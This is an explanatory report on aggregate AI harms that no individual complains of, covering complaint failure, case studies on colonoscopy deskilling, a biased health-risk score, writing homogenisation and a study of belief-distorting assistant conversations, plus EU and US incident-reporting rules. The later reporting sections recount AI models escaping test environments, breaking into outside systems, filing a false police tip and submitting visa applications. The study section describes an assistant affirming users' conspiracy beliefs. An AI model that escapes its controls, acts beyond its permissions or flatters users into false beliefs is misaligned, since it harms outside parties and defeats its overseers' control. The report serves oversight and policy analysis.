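# Oversight of AI harms that appear only in aggregate and never in individual complaints

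## What an aggregate harm is and why no one complains of it

An aggregate harm is visible in figures for many people but not in any one person's experience. AI systems can easily cause such harms because one system may advise, rank or assess millions of people in much the same way, so slightly worse prospects for each person add up to many bad outcomes. Yet much regulation starts only when someone comes forward, such as a customer who complains, a worker who calls the inspectorate or a company that reports an accident. Hardly anyone knows when there is an aggregate harm to report.

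Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people suffer some bad outcome in a year, such as an emergency hospital stay. Among users of a certain AI system, who are otherwise just like everyone else, the figure is 12 in 1,000. If 10 million people use the system, 120,000 of them are hospitalized, of whom 100,000 would have been hospitalized anyway. The system therefore accounts for 20,000 extra cases, and the chance that it caused any particular user's stay is one in six. Nothing in that person's own history shows whether it did, even to a doctor with the full medical file.

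The one in six figure assumes that the system only adds cases, but it might also prevent some. If it caused 5 cases per 1,000 users and prevented 3, the rate would still be 12 in 1,000, but the system would have caused 5 of every 12 sufferers' stays. One in six is therefore a minimum, and population figures cannot be used to work out how much higher the true share is, which matters once a sufferer goes to court. The 20,000 figure depends on measuring the gap between 10 and 12, which takes a large sample. Assuming a tiny risk and multiplying it by a huge population is much less reliable. UNSCEAR, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, advises against doing so for doses no higher than natural background radiation, according to World Nuclear News' *UN approves radiation advice*.

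Epidemiologists have long worked with this gap between the person and the population. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* recounts Geoffrey Rose's argument that why a particular individual falls ill and why one population has more illness than another are separate questions with different answers. In the example, only the population question has an answer. According to *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine*, Rose also observed that many people at small risk may produce more cases than a few people at high risk. A system that put one in ten of its 10,000 users in hospital would cause 1,000 extra stays, and people would probably hear about it. The system in the example puts only one user in 500 in hospital but causes twenty times as many extra stays.

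### Three kinds of aggregate harm

A harm is *untraceable* when a system hurts particular people but nobody can tell which ones. For example, a symptom-checking app might reassure people slightly too often, so that a few more of them than usual reach hospital late. The app delayed specific people, but no one can find out who they are.

A *group-level harm* exists only as a pattern across people, such as a disparity or a loss of variety. If a thousand schools adopt the same writing tutor, for example, their pupils' essays may grow more alike though each is as good as before, and no individual pupil has lost anything. Disparities usually also involve harm to individuals that can't be traced. If a hiring filter rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, some women have lost jobs, though nobody can tell which ones. The disparity itself is a further fact about the whole set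 of decisions. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, note that individuals bear the harm of discrimination, while the commonly accepted notions of fairness apply to aggregates. The legal scholar Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, draws a related distinction between collective harm, the sum of harms to members of a group, and societal harm, which sets back an interest that everyone shares. One such interest is living in a society that treats its citizens equally, which even people the biased system never assessed share.

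A *welcomed harm* is one that its victims like while it is happening. A companion app might flatter its users, who give it top ratings while their friendships lapse. (All three illustrations are invented, though researchers have found real harms of this general kind in data.) Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a subtler version, in which someone keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule. Over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts, and other explanations become harder to consider. They present this as a scenario to investigate and give no evidence that it is common.

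Welcomed harm is the most contestable of the three, because someone other than the victim has to call it a harm. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) defines an injurious experience as one "disvalued by the person to whom it occurs". On that definition the flattered user has no injury, at least for now. One could reply that the user does disvalue losing friends and has not connected the loss with the app, but that reply works only if the user really has lost friends. Li and colleagues point out that advice is supposed to change people, and that studies of AI companions have found momentary drops in loneliness after use. They ask anyone who alleges harm to specify an adverse outcome and then examine how it relates to use of the system. Otherwise, a regulator could apply the label "welcomed harm" to any popular product it dislikes.

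### Why complaints fail to arrive

To complain, a person has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can see. A rejected job applicant sees the rejection but not the other applications or what a different filter would have done with them. Discrimination by people often shows in a hostile remark or a rule with an obvious target, and European courts have relied on such cues. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) that algorithms give no similar cues, so people may never learn that a system put them at a disadvantage and "lack a starting point to raise a claim". Smuha calls this the knowledge gap problem.

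Outsiders also have difficulty identifying these harms. Li and colleagues observe that an investigator can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, whereas a slow change in someone's confidence or reliance on an assistant may leave no comparable trace. Even when the change is clear, its cause may be uncertain. If a user grows more isolated while talking to an assistant every evening, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the user may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both.

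Many harms are also too small to be worth anyone's trouble, which Smuha calls the threshold problem. If each extra hospital stay in the example costs the patient €6,000, the 20,000 extra stays cost €120 million. Spread over all 10 million users, that is an expected loss of €12 each, which is too little to hire a lawyer over. Rose's point about prevention also applies. A fix that would spare the population 20,000 hospital stays would spare each user only a 1 in 500 chance of one, so no user has much reason to campaign for it. The people who do end up in hospital lose €6,000 and have good reason to complain, but they don't because they cannot tell whether the system had anything to do with it.

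Smuha notes that societal harm tends to come from widespread or repeated use, with several organisations contributing, and that it often appears only over the longer term. By then, a user may have switched products, and the company may have replaced the version that caused the harm.

People also accept some harms. In what Smuha calls the egocentrism problem, an individual consents to a practice in exchange for a perceived gain, and that consent undermines anyone who wants to act on the individual's behalf. The victim of a welcomed harm may not notice any loss, unlike someone who hands over personal data for a free service and has some idea that they are giving something up.

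Someone who overcomes these obstacles may still find no rule to invoke. Smuha argues that EU law relies heavily on individuals who can show a breach of their own rights, and that third parties usually cannot invoke those rights for them. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), similarly describes the EU's newer digital rules as focused on identifiable individual harm and as doing little to address the combined effect of many design decisions that are each lawful.

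### Unnoticed harm and unreported harm

People also stay silent about harms they know of. A warehouse worker sees that a machine has lost its safety guard but says nothing for fear of dismissal. A customer notices an overcharge but does not want to wait on hold to report it. These harms are *unreported*, meaning that the person knows what happened and who is responsible but does not come forward. A harm is *unnoticed* when the person does not know that anything is wrong, or does not know that the system contributed to it. The regulator receives no complaint in either case, but the two kinds of harm call for different remedies.

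Felstiner and colleagues offer a way to tell them apart by dividing the path to a dispute into three steps: *naming*, in which a person recognises an experience as an injury; *blaming*, in which the person holds someone else responsible; and *claiming*, in which the person asks whoever they blame for a remedy. Their example is shipyard workers who installed insulation and developed asbestosis, a lung disease. The workers took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. They named the injury only when they came to see this trouble as a problem, and a worker who then held the employer or the asbestos manufacturer responsible was blaming.

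When a harm simply goes unreported, the victim has named the injury and blamed someone for it but makes no claim. With aggregate harms, the process stops earlier, at a point that varies from case to case. The hospital patient in the worked example can easily name the injury but has no sound basis for blaming the system. The woman whom the hiring filter rejected may not even name an injury, because rejection is an ordinary event. The flattered user of the companion app counts the experience as a benefit.

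Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981) point out in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* that even a well-designed large survey of grievances cannot record injuries that people never perceived. Felstiner and colleagues imagine a population in which 30 percent will develop cancer from radiation but only 10 percent know that they are sick. A researcher can detect the missing 20 percent only if they already have the 30 percent figure from another source.

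Hotlines, simpler forms and protection against retaliation can lead people to report harms they have noticed, but they do very little for harms no one has noticed. Much of the research on complaints in older fields of regulation, such as workplaces and consumer markets, concerns people who noticed a problem and did not report it. If complaints are a poor guide to harms that people notice, they are presumably a worse guide to harms that people do not notice. But evidence that better complaint channels work well for missing safety guards is no reason to expect them to work for the 20,000 extra hospital stays.

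Some of the 120,000 patients will suspect the system and write in, so it is not strictly true that no one complains. If they are typical of the rest, five in six will be wrong, and no one will be able to tell from a letter whether its writer is right. An official who considered each letter separately would therefore have decent grounds for dismissing every one.

### Looking with and without a complaint

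*Reactive enforcement* means inspecting or investigating because someone complained or reported an accident. *Proactive enforcement* means inspecting, testing or measuring without waiting for a complaint or report. In *passive surveillance*, an agency collects the reports people choose to send in, while in *active surveillance* it gathers data on a defined population whether or not anyone reports. *Post-market monitoring* is a provider's duty to collect and analyse data on its product after release. The EU's AI Act imposes this duty on providers of high-risk systems.

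Most existing collections of AI harms are lists of *incidents*, separate events in which a system caused harm or nearly did. Such a list is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose reports about a chatbot rise from 500 to 1,000 in a year. The chatbot may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may be using it, or a newspaper story may have prompted more users to report problems. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that raw counts don't separate these explanations. They add that databases built from news stories over-represent acute, dramatic events and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones, which makes aggregate harms less likely to be recorded.

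Dividing a count by the *exposure*, the number of people or decisions the system touches, gives a rate. In the worked example, the exposure is 10 million users. A rate means little without the *base rate*, which is how often the bad outcome happens without the system, here 10 in 1,000. Dividing the rate with the system, 12 in 1,000, by the base rate gives a *relative risk* of 1.2.

A gap like that is a *signal*, a statistical departure from the expected rate that calls for investigation but does not yet prove a cause. In real data, unlike in the example, the users might have been in worse health to begin with, and then the system would not have caused the gap. Drug regulators use the word a little more broadly. In the European Medicines Agency's guidance, *GVP Module IX*, a signal is information from any source, including observations and experiments, that suggests a new and potentially causal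 association.

### Five views and three questions

There are five main views on how an oversight regime should find aggregate harms. The narrowest is that companies should report only severe, identifiable events, and other institutions should deal with diffuse harms. A second is that individual reports should be pooled. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that any evaluation of a system after release must take account of what individual users experienced, and proposes collecting their accounts in a structured way. A third is that the whole population should be actively monitored, so that detection does not depend on anyone choosing to report a problem. A fourth is that companies, which hold the usage data, should do post-market monitoring, and a fifth is that outside testers and auditors should look for the harms.

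These views differ on whether complaints lead regulators to the harm, whether looking for harm without a complaint reduces it, and how strong a statistical signal must be to justify action against a system that may turn out not to have caused harm. Food safety, occupational health and consumer protection have evidence on these questions.

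## AI harms that were found in data and not through complaints

Researchers have found cases of all three kinds of aggregate harm by comparing large numbers of records, but the cases differ in how much they establish. The racial disparity in a hospital algorithm is well established. Doctors' detection of bowel growths fell, but something other than AI may have caused the fall. The other two patterns, writing that grows more alike and conversations that may mislead people who enjoy them, are fairly well documented, but whether they amount to harm is disputed.

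### Missed growths in the bowel

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can analyse the video live and mark possible growths. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, describes a pooled analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 patients. AI raised the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, by 20% and cut the share of adenomas missed by 55%, mostly because doctors found more very small growths. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors who regularly use such a tool perform when it is off.

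Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. Researchers compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. Nineteen endoscopists, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, carried out all 1,443 examinations. They found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the introduction and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

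At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, 39 more than they did. If the AI caused the whole drop, then about 39 of the 503 patients who went home without a finding had an adenoma that the same doctors would have caught a few months earlier, but nobody can tell which patients they were. A patient who develops cancer years later might complain, but would have no reason to mention the AI, because doctors missed adenomas before it arrived and it was off during these examinations. The doctors couldn't have reported the problem either, because they didn't know about the growths they overlooked. The researchers could see the drop only because they had records of what each examination found and whether the AI was on, including records from before the tool arrived.

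It is much less clear that the AI caused the drop in detection. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. That gave the centres room for more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 before to 1,382 after, including those done with AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the drop remained. The later group also contained more men, which should have raised detection. But the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come for an examination. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and trends over time to the possible explanations.

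With the AI on, the detection rate in the later period was 25.3%, below the 28.4% from before the tool arrived, though that difference could be chance. If the tool helps, doctors using it should do better than they did before they had it, so this figure doesn't fit easily with the idea that they simply got worse without it. Perhaps they had lost more skill than the tool could make up for. Budzyń and colleagues lean toward this explanation, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unassisted work had already suffered. But a change in the patients would explain the figure about as well.

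A Norwegian follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Among experienced endoscopists, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres went from 28.3% before the AI to 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among inexperienced ones, it went from 31.9% to 39.5% and then 36.3%. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first, but the data for experienced endoscopists are still compatible with odds of detection about a quarter lower than before.

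The two studies do not quite contradict each other, because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the tool is gone. If so, deskilling would matter most in the ordinary situation where a hospital keeps its AI but does not use it in every examination. They also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection held steady after the AI was introduced, but caution that doctors may improve anyway over such a long period. Budzyń and colleagues call for a randomised crossover trial, which would be the way to settle the question.

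Even if the drop is real, its effect on health is uncertain. Advanced adenomas are the more worrying kind, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Higher detection rates are associated with fewer later cancers, but *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another review, points out that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces cancer cases or deaths. If finding more tiny adenomas does little to prevent cancer, missing some will have led to few extra cases.

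### A health-risk score that predicted cost

Many American health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The help is expensive, so they use commercial software to choose who gets it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that one widely used product put Black patients at a disadvantage. Industry estimates at the time suggested that such tools scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

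The bias came from what the developers had chosen to predict. They wanted to rank patients by their need for care, but databases do not record need directly, so the algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Care usually costs more for sick people than for healthy ones, but Black patients had less access to it, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. An algorithm that predicted cost correctly would therefore give a Black patient a lower score than a White patient with the same illnesses. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration.

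Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a ranking without this gap by replacing White patients above the cut-off, one at a time, with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

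Someone who only counted who got into the programme would have missed the disparity, and might have concluded that the software favoured Black patients. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 18% of the programme, and their average score was slightly higher than that of White patients (the 52nd percentile against the 50th). Finding the disparity required comparing the scores with medical records to see how ill patients actually were. Outside researchers seldom get both the scores and the records, because most such algorithms are proprietary.

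A complaint would have failed. Patients who missed out could not compare their scores and illnesses with other people's, and many presumably did not know that a score existed. If a Black patient had complained anyway, the hospital could have truthfully replied that it treated White patients with the same score the same way.

The study covers one hospital, and the 46.5% figure depends on using the number of chronic conditions as the measure of need. Counting diagnoses might understate the gap, since people with less access to doctors are less likely to have their illnesses diagnosed. Some of the victims are easier to find than the patients with missed adenomas. Anyone with the data could rank the patients by illness and list those who would have gained a place. The list would vary with the measure, though, and nobody would know whether a place would have made a particular patient healthier.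 This is still the easiest of the cases to call a harm, because healthier people received help ahead of sicker ones.

### Better work that is more alike

Sameness in writing is a more purely group-level harm. To measure it, researchers typically convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, calculate how similar each pair of texts is, and compare the average similarity for people who used AI with the average for people who did not.

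*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises the best-known result, which comes from Doshi and Hauser (2024). Readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from an AI, but those stories resembled one another more than stories by writers working alone. Most other experiments have had similar results. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies of AI and creative tasks, with 8,214 participants in all. People who worked with AI produced a less diverse set of ideas, by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect.

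The size of the effect varies widely, at least when the AI works alone. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares ideas generated by the language models GPT-3 and GPT-4 with ideas from people in five datasets. The AI ideas were less diverse in all five, but the gap ranged from 0.38 standard deviations to more than 5. Much of this variation presumably depends on the task and on how people prompt the model. A model may repeat itself less when many people bring it their own half-formed ideas than when it is asked the same question many times.

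Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, looked at arguments as well as style. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use an AI model. Heavy use of the model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took neither side. Although access was random, participants decided how much to use the model, and those without a firm opinion may have relied on it more, which weakens the evidence that heavy use caused the increase.

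Their second experiment avoids that problem. They took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021 before ChatGPT's release, and had three companies' models revise them using the expert feedback the students had received. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions, while the models' revisions were larger and pushed the essays in the same direction, towards a style and content unlike any of the human essays. This happened even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. The comparison needed essays that AI could not have influenced, and new ones are getting harder to collect.

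An individual complaint would probably not have revealed this. Heavy users in the first experiment reported more often that their essays were less creative and not in their own voice, and one of them might have complained about that. But they had no way of knowing that other people's essays were drifting in the same direction. Teachers are better placed, and one who reads thirty essays in an evening may sense that they have become alike, but the marks will not show it. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that assessing quality alone cannot detect convergence.

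It is harder to say whether convergence is harmful. If a thousand people adopt the same clear way of structuring an argument, their essays will become more alike, and most readers will be better off. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a large computing conference, cites Sourati and colleagues, who analyzed 880,000 texts and found that language models made writing more uniform and less complex while the core content stayed the same. Clearer prose seems worth losing some variety in phrasing, if that is all people lose.

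Losing variety in ideas could be more serious. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research by Hao and colleagues (2024), which found that scientists who used AI had three to five times the output and citations, while science as a whole covered a narrower range of topics. If the neglected topics would have produced useful results, everyone loses, including people who have never used AI. But nobody has measured what those topics would have yielded, so the evidence that variety is shrinking is currently much stronger than the evidence that this does harm.

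### Conversations that users liked

The best evidence on harm that users welcome comes from Anthropic's own records of conversations with its assistant, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million of these conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations that might distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values. In one pattern, Claude agreed emphatically that ordinary events proved a conspiracy against the user. In another, it wrote complete romantic messages, which users appeared to send unchanged.

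To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger version rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each distortion. Anthropic reports severe potential in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs about reality, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

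Even at these low rates, Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The estimate depends on an AI's ratings of conversations. When the researchers checked these against people's ratings, more than 95% fell within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale. This is a lenient test, because a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" would pass. Since severe cases occur in only about 1 in 1,300 conversations, a few such mistakes could change the estimate considerably.

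The larger difficulty is that the ratings measure potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's influence over a patient, which could do harm but usually does good. They also searched for signs that harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 5 in 10,000 conversations and of distorted actions in about 2 in 10,000. Some of these users had ended relationships or lost money. The true rates may well be higher, since someone who regrets following advice may not tell the chatbot. But the study had no comparison group, so the transcripts cannot show how much difference Claude made. A person who already believed that neighbours were spying on them might have gone on believing it without Claude.

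Sharma and colleagues' study therefore only partly meets Li and colleagues' demand for a specified adverse outcome. A broken relationship that the user blames on a message Claude wrote would qualify. But a user who asks Claude for a moral verdict and accepts it might just be taking advice, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may have a robust desire to defer. The study also treats each conversation separately, so it could not detect someone's judgement slowly changing over months. Anthropic says its own safeguards have a similar gap, because they work mainly on single exchanges.

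The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. People who give ratings may not be typical, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. But if users had recognised these conversations as harmful, they would probably have rated them lower.

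The pattern changed when users showed signs of having acted against their own values or adopted a moral judgement that was not theirs. These users gave fewer thumbs up than average, and many had noticed that something was wrong and told Claude so, with remarks such as "you made me do stupid things". A good complaint channel might reach them, but it would do little for users who had come to believe something false, because they still gave more thumbs up than average and most showed no regret. A company that looked for problems by reading its thumbs-down conversations would tend to miss this second group.

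## The case for reporting only severe, identifiable events

Most laws that make AI companies report harm cover only severe, discrete events, such as a death, a blackout or a model that escapes its developer's control. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all have laws of this kind. Defenders of this approach argue that a duty to report works only for things a company can recognise, date and describe. They can still consider diffuse harms important, but they think other institutions should look for them.

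### Why a narrow duty appeals

A company can obey a reporting rule only if it can tell when the rule applies, and penalties make this more important. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. A fine for not reporting that users' prospects had become slightly worse is much harder to justify than a fine for concealing a death, because the company may not have known about the change and statisticians might dispute it.

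Regulators also have limited time. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a large chatbot could have about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. If the law required a report on each one, a single company would file almost 28 million reports a year, many about conversations that harmed nobody.

An event also gives investigators somewhere to start. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. According to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, investigations of this kind have produced concrete lessons about building safer systems, though their limited scope left important questions open. By contrast, Budzyń and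 colleagues had the records of 1,443 colonoscopies and still could not establish whether AI had caused the drop in detection.

Another argument is that companies do not yet reliably report even obvious events. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives two examples from the break-ins of 2026. OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal to tell the government, and then emailed an address for general enquiries. Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside lab was testing it, and Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until the *Wall Street Journal* asked. It seems reasonable to fix this before asking companies to report small shifts in a hospitalization rate.

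In July, an Anthropic model under test sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and the police learned of it in early October, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, so most of the delay came before the company knew. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents that had not previously come to light. A tighter reporting deadline does not help when the company has not noticed the event, so even discrete events sometimes need someone to search for them.

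### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* discusses:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
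- serious harm to property or the environment.

Each of the four outcomes counts only if it has already happened, so a near miss doesn't qualify. *AI Act incident notification* calls it odd that a law otherwise based on assessing risks defines an incident as a risk that has materialised.

Article 73 applies the definition to high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring and credit scoring. The provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If the system behind the 20,000 extra hospital stays were high-risk, an emergency stay would presumably count as serious harm to health, and the word "indirectly" covers a broad range of causes. But for any one of the 120,000 patients, the figures support only a one-in-six chance that the system was responsible. It may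 be close to certain that the system caused some of the stays, but Article 73 does not obviously cover this case, because the provider cannot say which stays it is reporting.

The fundamental-rights limb is more promising. EU equality law prohibits indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. Because this is a pattern across people, a biased hiring filter could breach EU law even if nobody can say which women lost jobs. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of what a financial firm would have to report. Article 73 also covers what the European Commission (2025) calls "widespread infringements" in its draft guidance, the Act's term for unlawful conduct that harms, or is likely to harm, the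 collective interests of people in several member states.

A company may have to report at least one kind of aggregate harm, but it would first have to conclude that its own product broke the law. Its lawyers will seldom reach that conclusion unprompted, because indirect discrimination is lawful when justified. Article 73 itself does not require anyone to compare rejection rates, though the separate duty in Article 72 to monitor products after release may. The makers of the American health-risk score could have remained unaware of its bias for years, because it predicted costs correctly. The duty to report breaches of fundamental-rights obligations also does not cover legal patterns, such as a thousand pupils' essays growing more alike.

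A proposed delay to the Act's high-risk rules would further limit Article 73 by postponing its practical effect. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these providers. The AI Office has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance, extends the duty to a model's whole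 life, not just its time on the market.

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, but it is not clear that it had to. Fischer and Presta doubt it, because the breach led to none of the four outcomes. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the breach reportable but warn that future ones may not be. The Commission has said in non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research and development before release, and this breach happened in an internal test.

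The AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems.

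This uncertainty weakens one of the main arguments for a narrow duty, which is that its triggers are clear. Specialists who have studied the Act disagree about whether the duty applies when one company's models break into another company's servers.

### The American thresholds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models and recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two occur when a person dies or is injured because someone stole or tampered with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or because the developer lost control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

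The law counts harm as "catastrophic" only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If each patient counted as seriously injured, the 20,000 extra hospital stays would be 400 times the casualty threshold, but they would not qualify because no single incident caused them.

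California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI. Fischer and Presta go further and say that no breakout so far has clearly met that threshold. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 shorten the reporting deadline but keep essentially the same definition of a reportable incident.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
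|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to one of the four outcomes, or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Original start August 2026; Commission proposed a delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | AI Office has enforcement powers |
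| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | Take effect at the start of 2027 |

No federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, but the US government began to build a process in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department form. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, responded that immediate disclosure of incidents was "not optional" for companies. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), who published the statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that it left the penalties unclear.

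The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build the reporting system. In November, the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith (Newsroom America, *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push*, 2026). In early December, it agreed with company leaders on deadlines for parts of a non-binding accord, including an end-of-month deadline for the labs to hire external safety auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

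Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance in October, which Hoefer describes. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. The guidance counts such an incident even if it affects nobody outside the company, and it provides channels for sharing near misses. This is considerably broader than the state laws, but it does no more to cover aggregate harm, because a companion app that flatters millions of people may be doing exactly what its developer trained it to do.

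Proposals to reform the state and EU rules mostly widen them. GovAI recommends adding near misses, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes requiring independent investigation of the more serious cases and trying out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. Matias and Zhang, of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, focus more on who reports. The developer of a model that anyone can download cannot see what happens to it afterwards, so they want reporting to span the whole supply chain. They also argue that a law should choose which systems to cover by their autonomy, tools and setting, because computing power is a poor guide to what an agent can do. More reporters would at least improve the odds that someone notices a pattern, but each report would still begin with an event that somebody had noticed.

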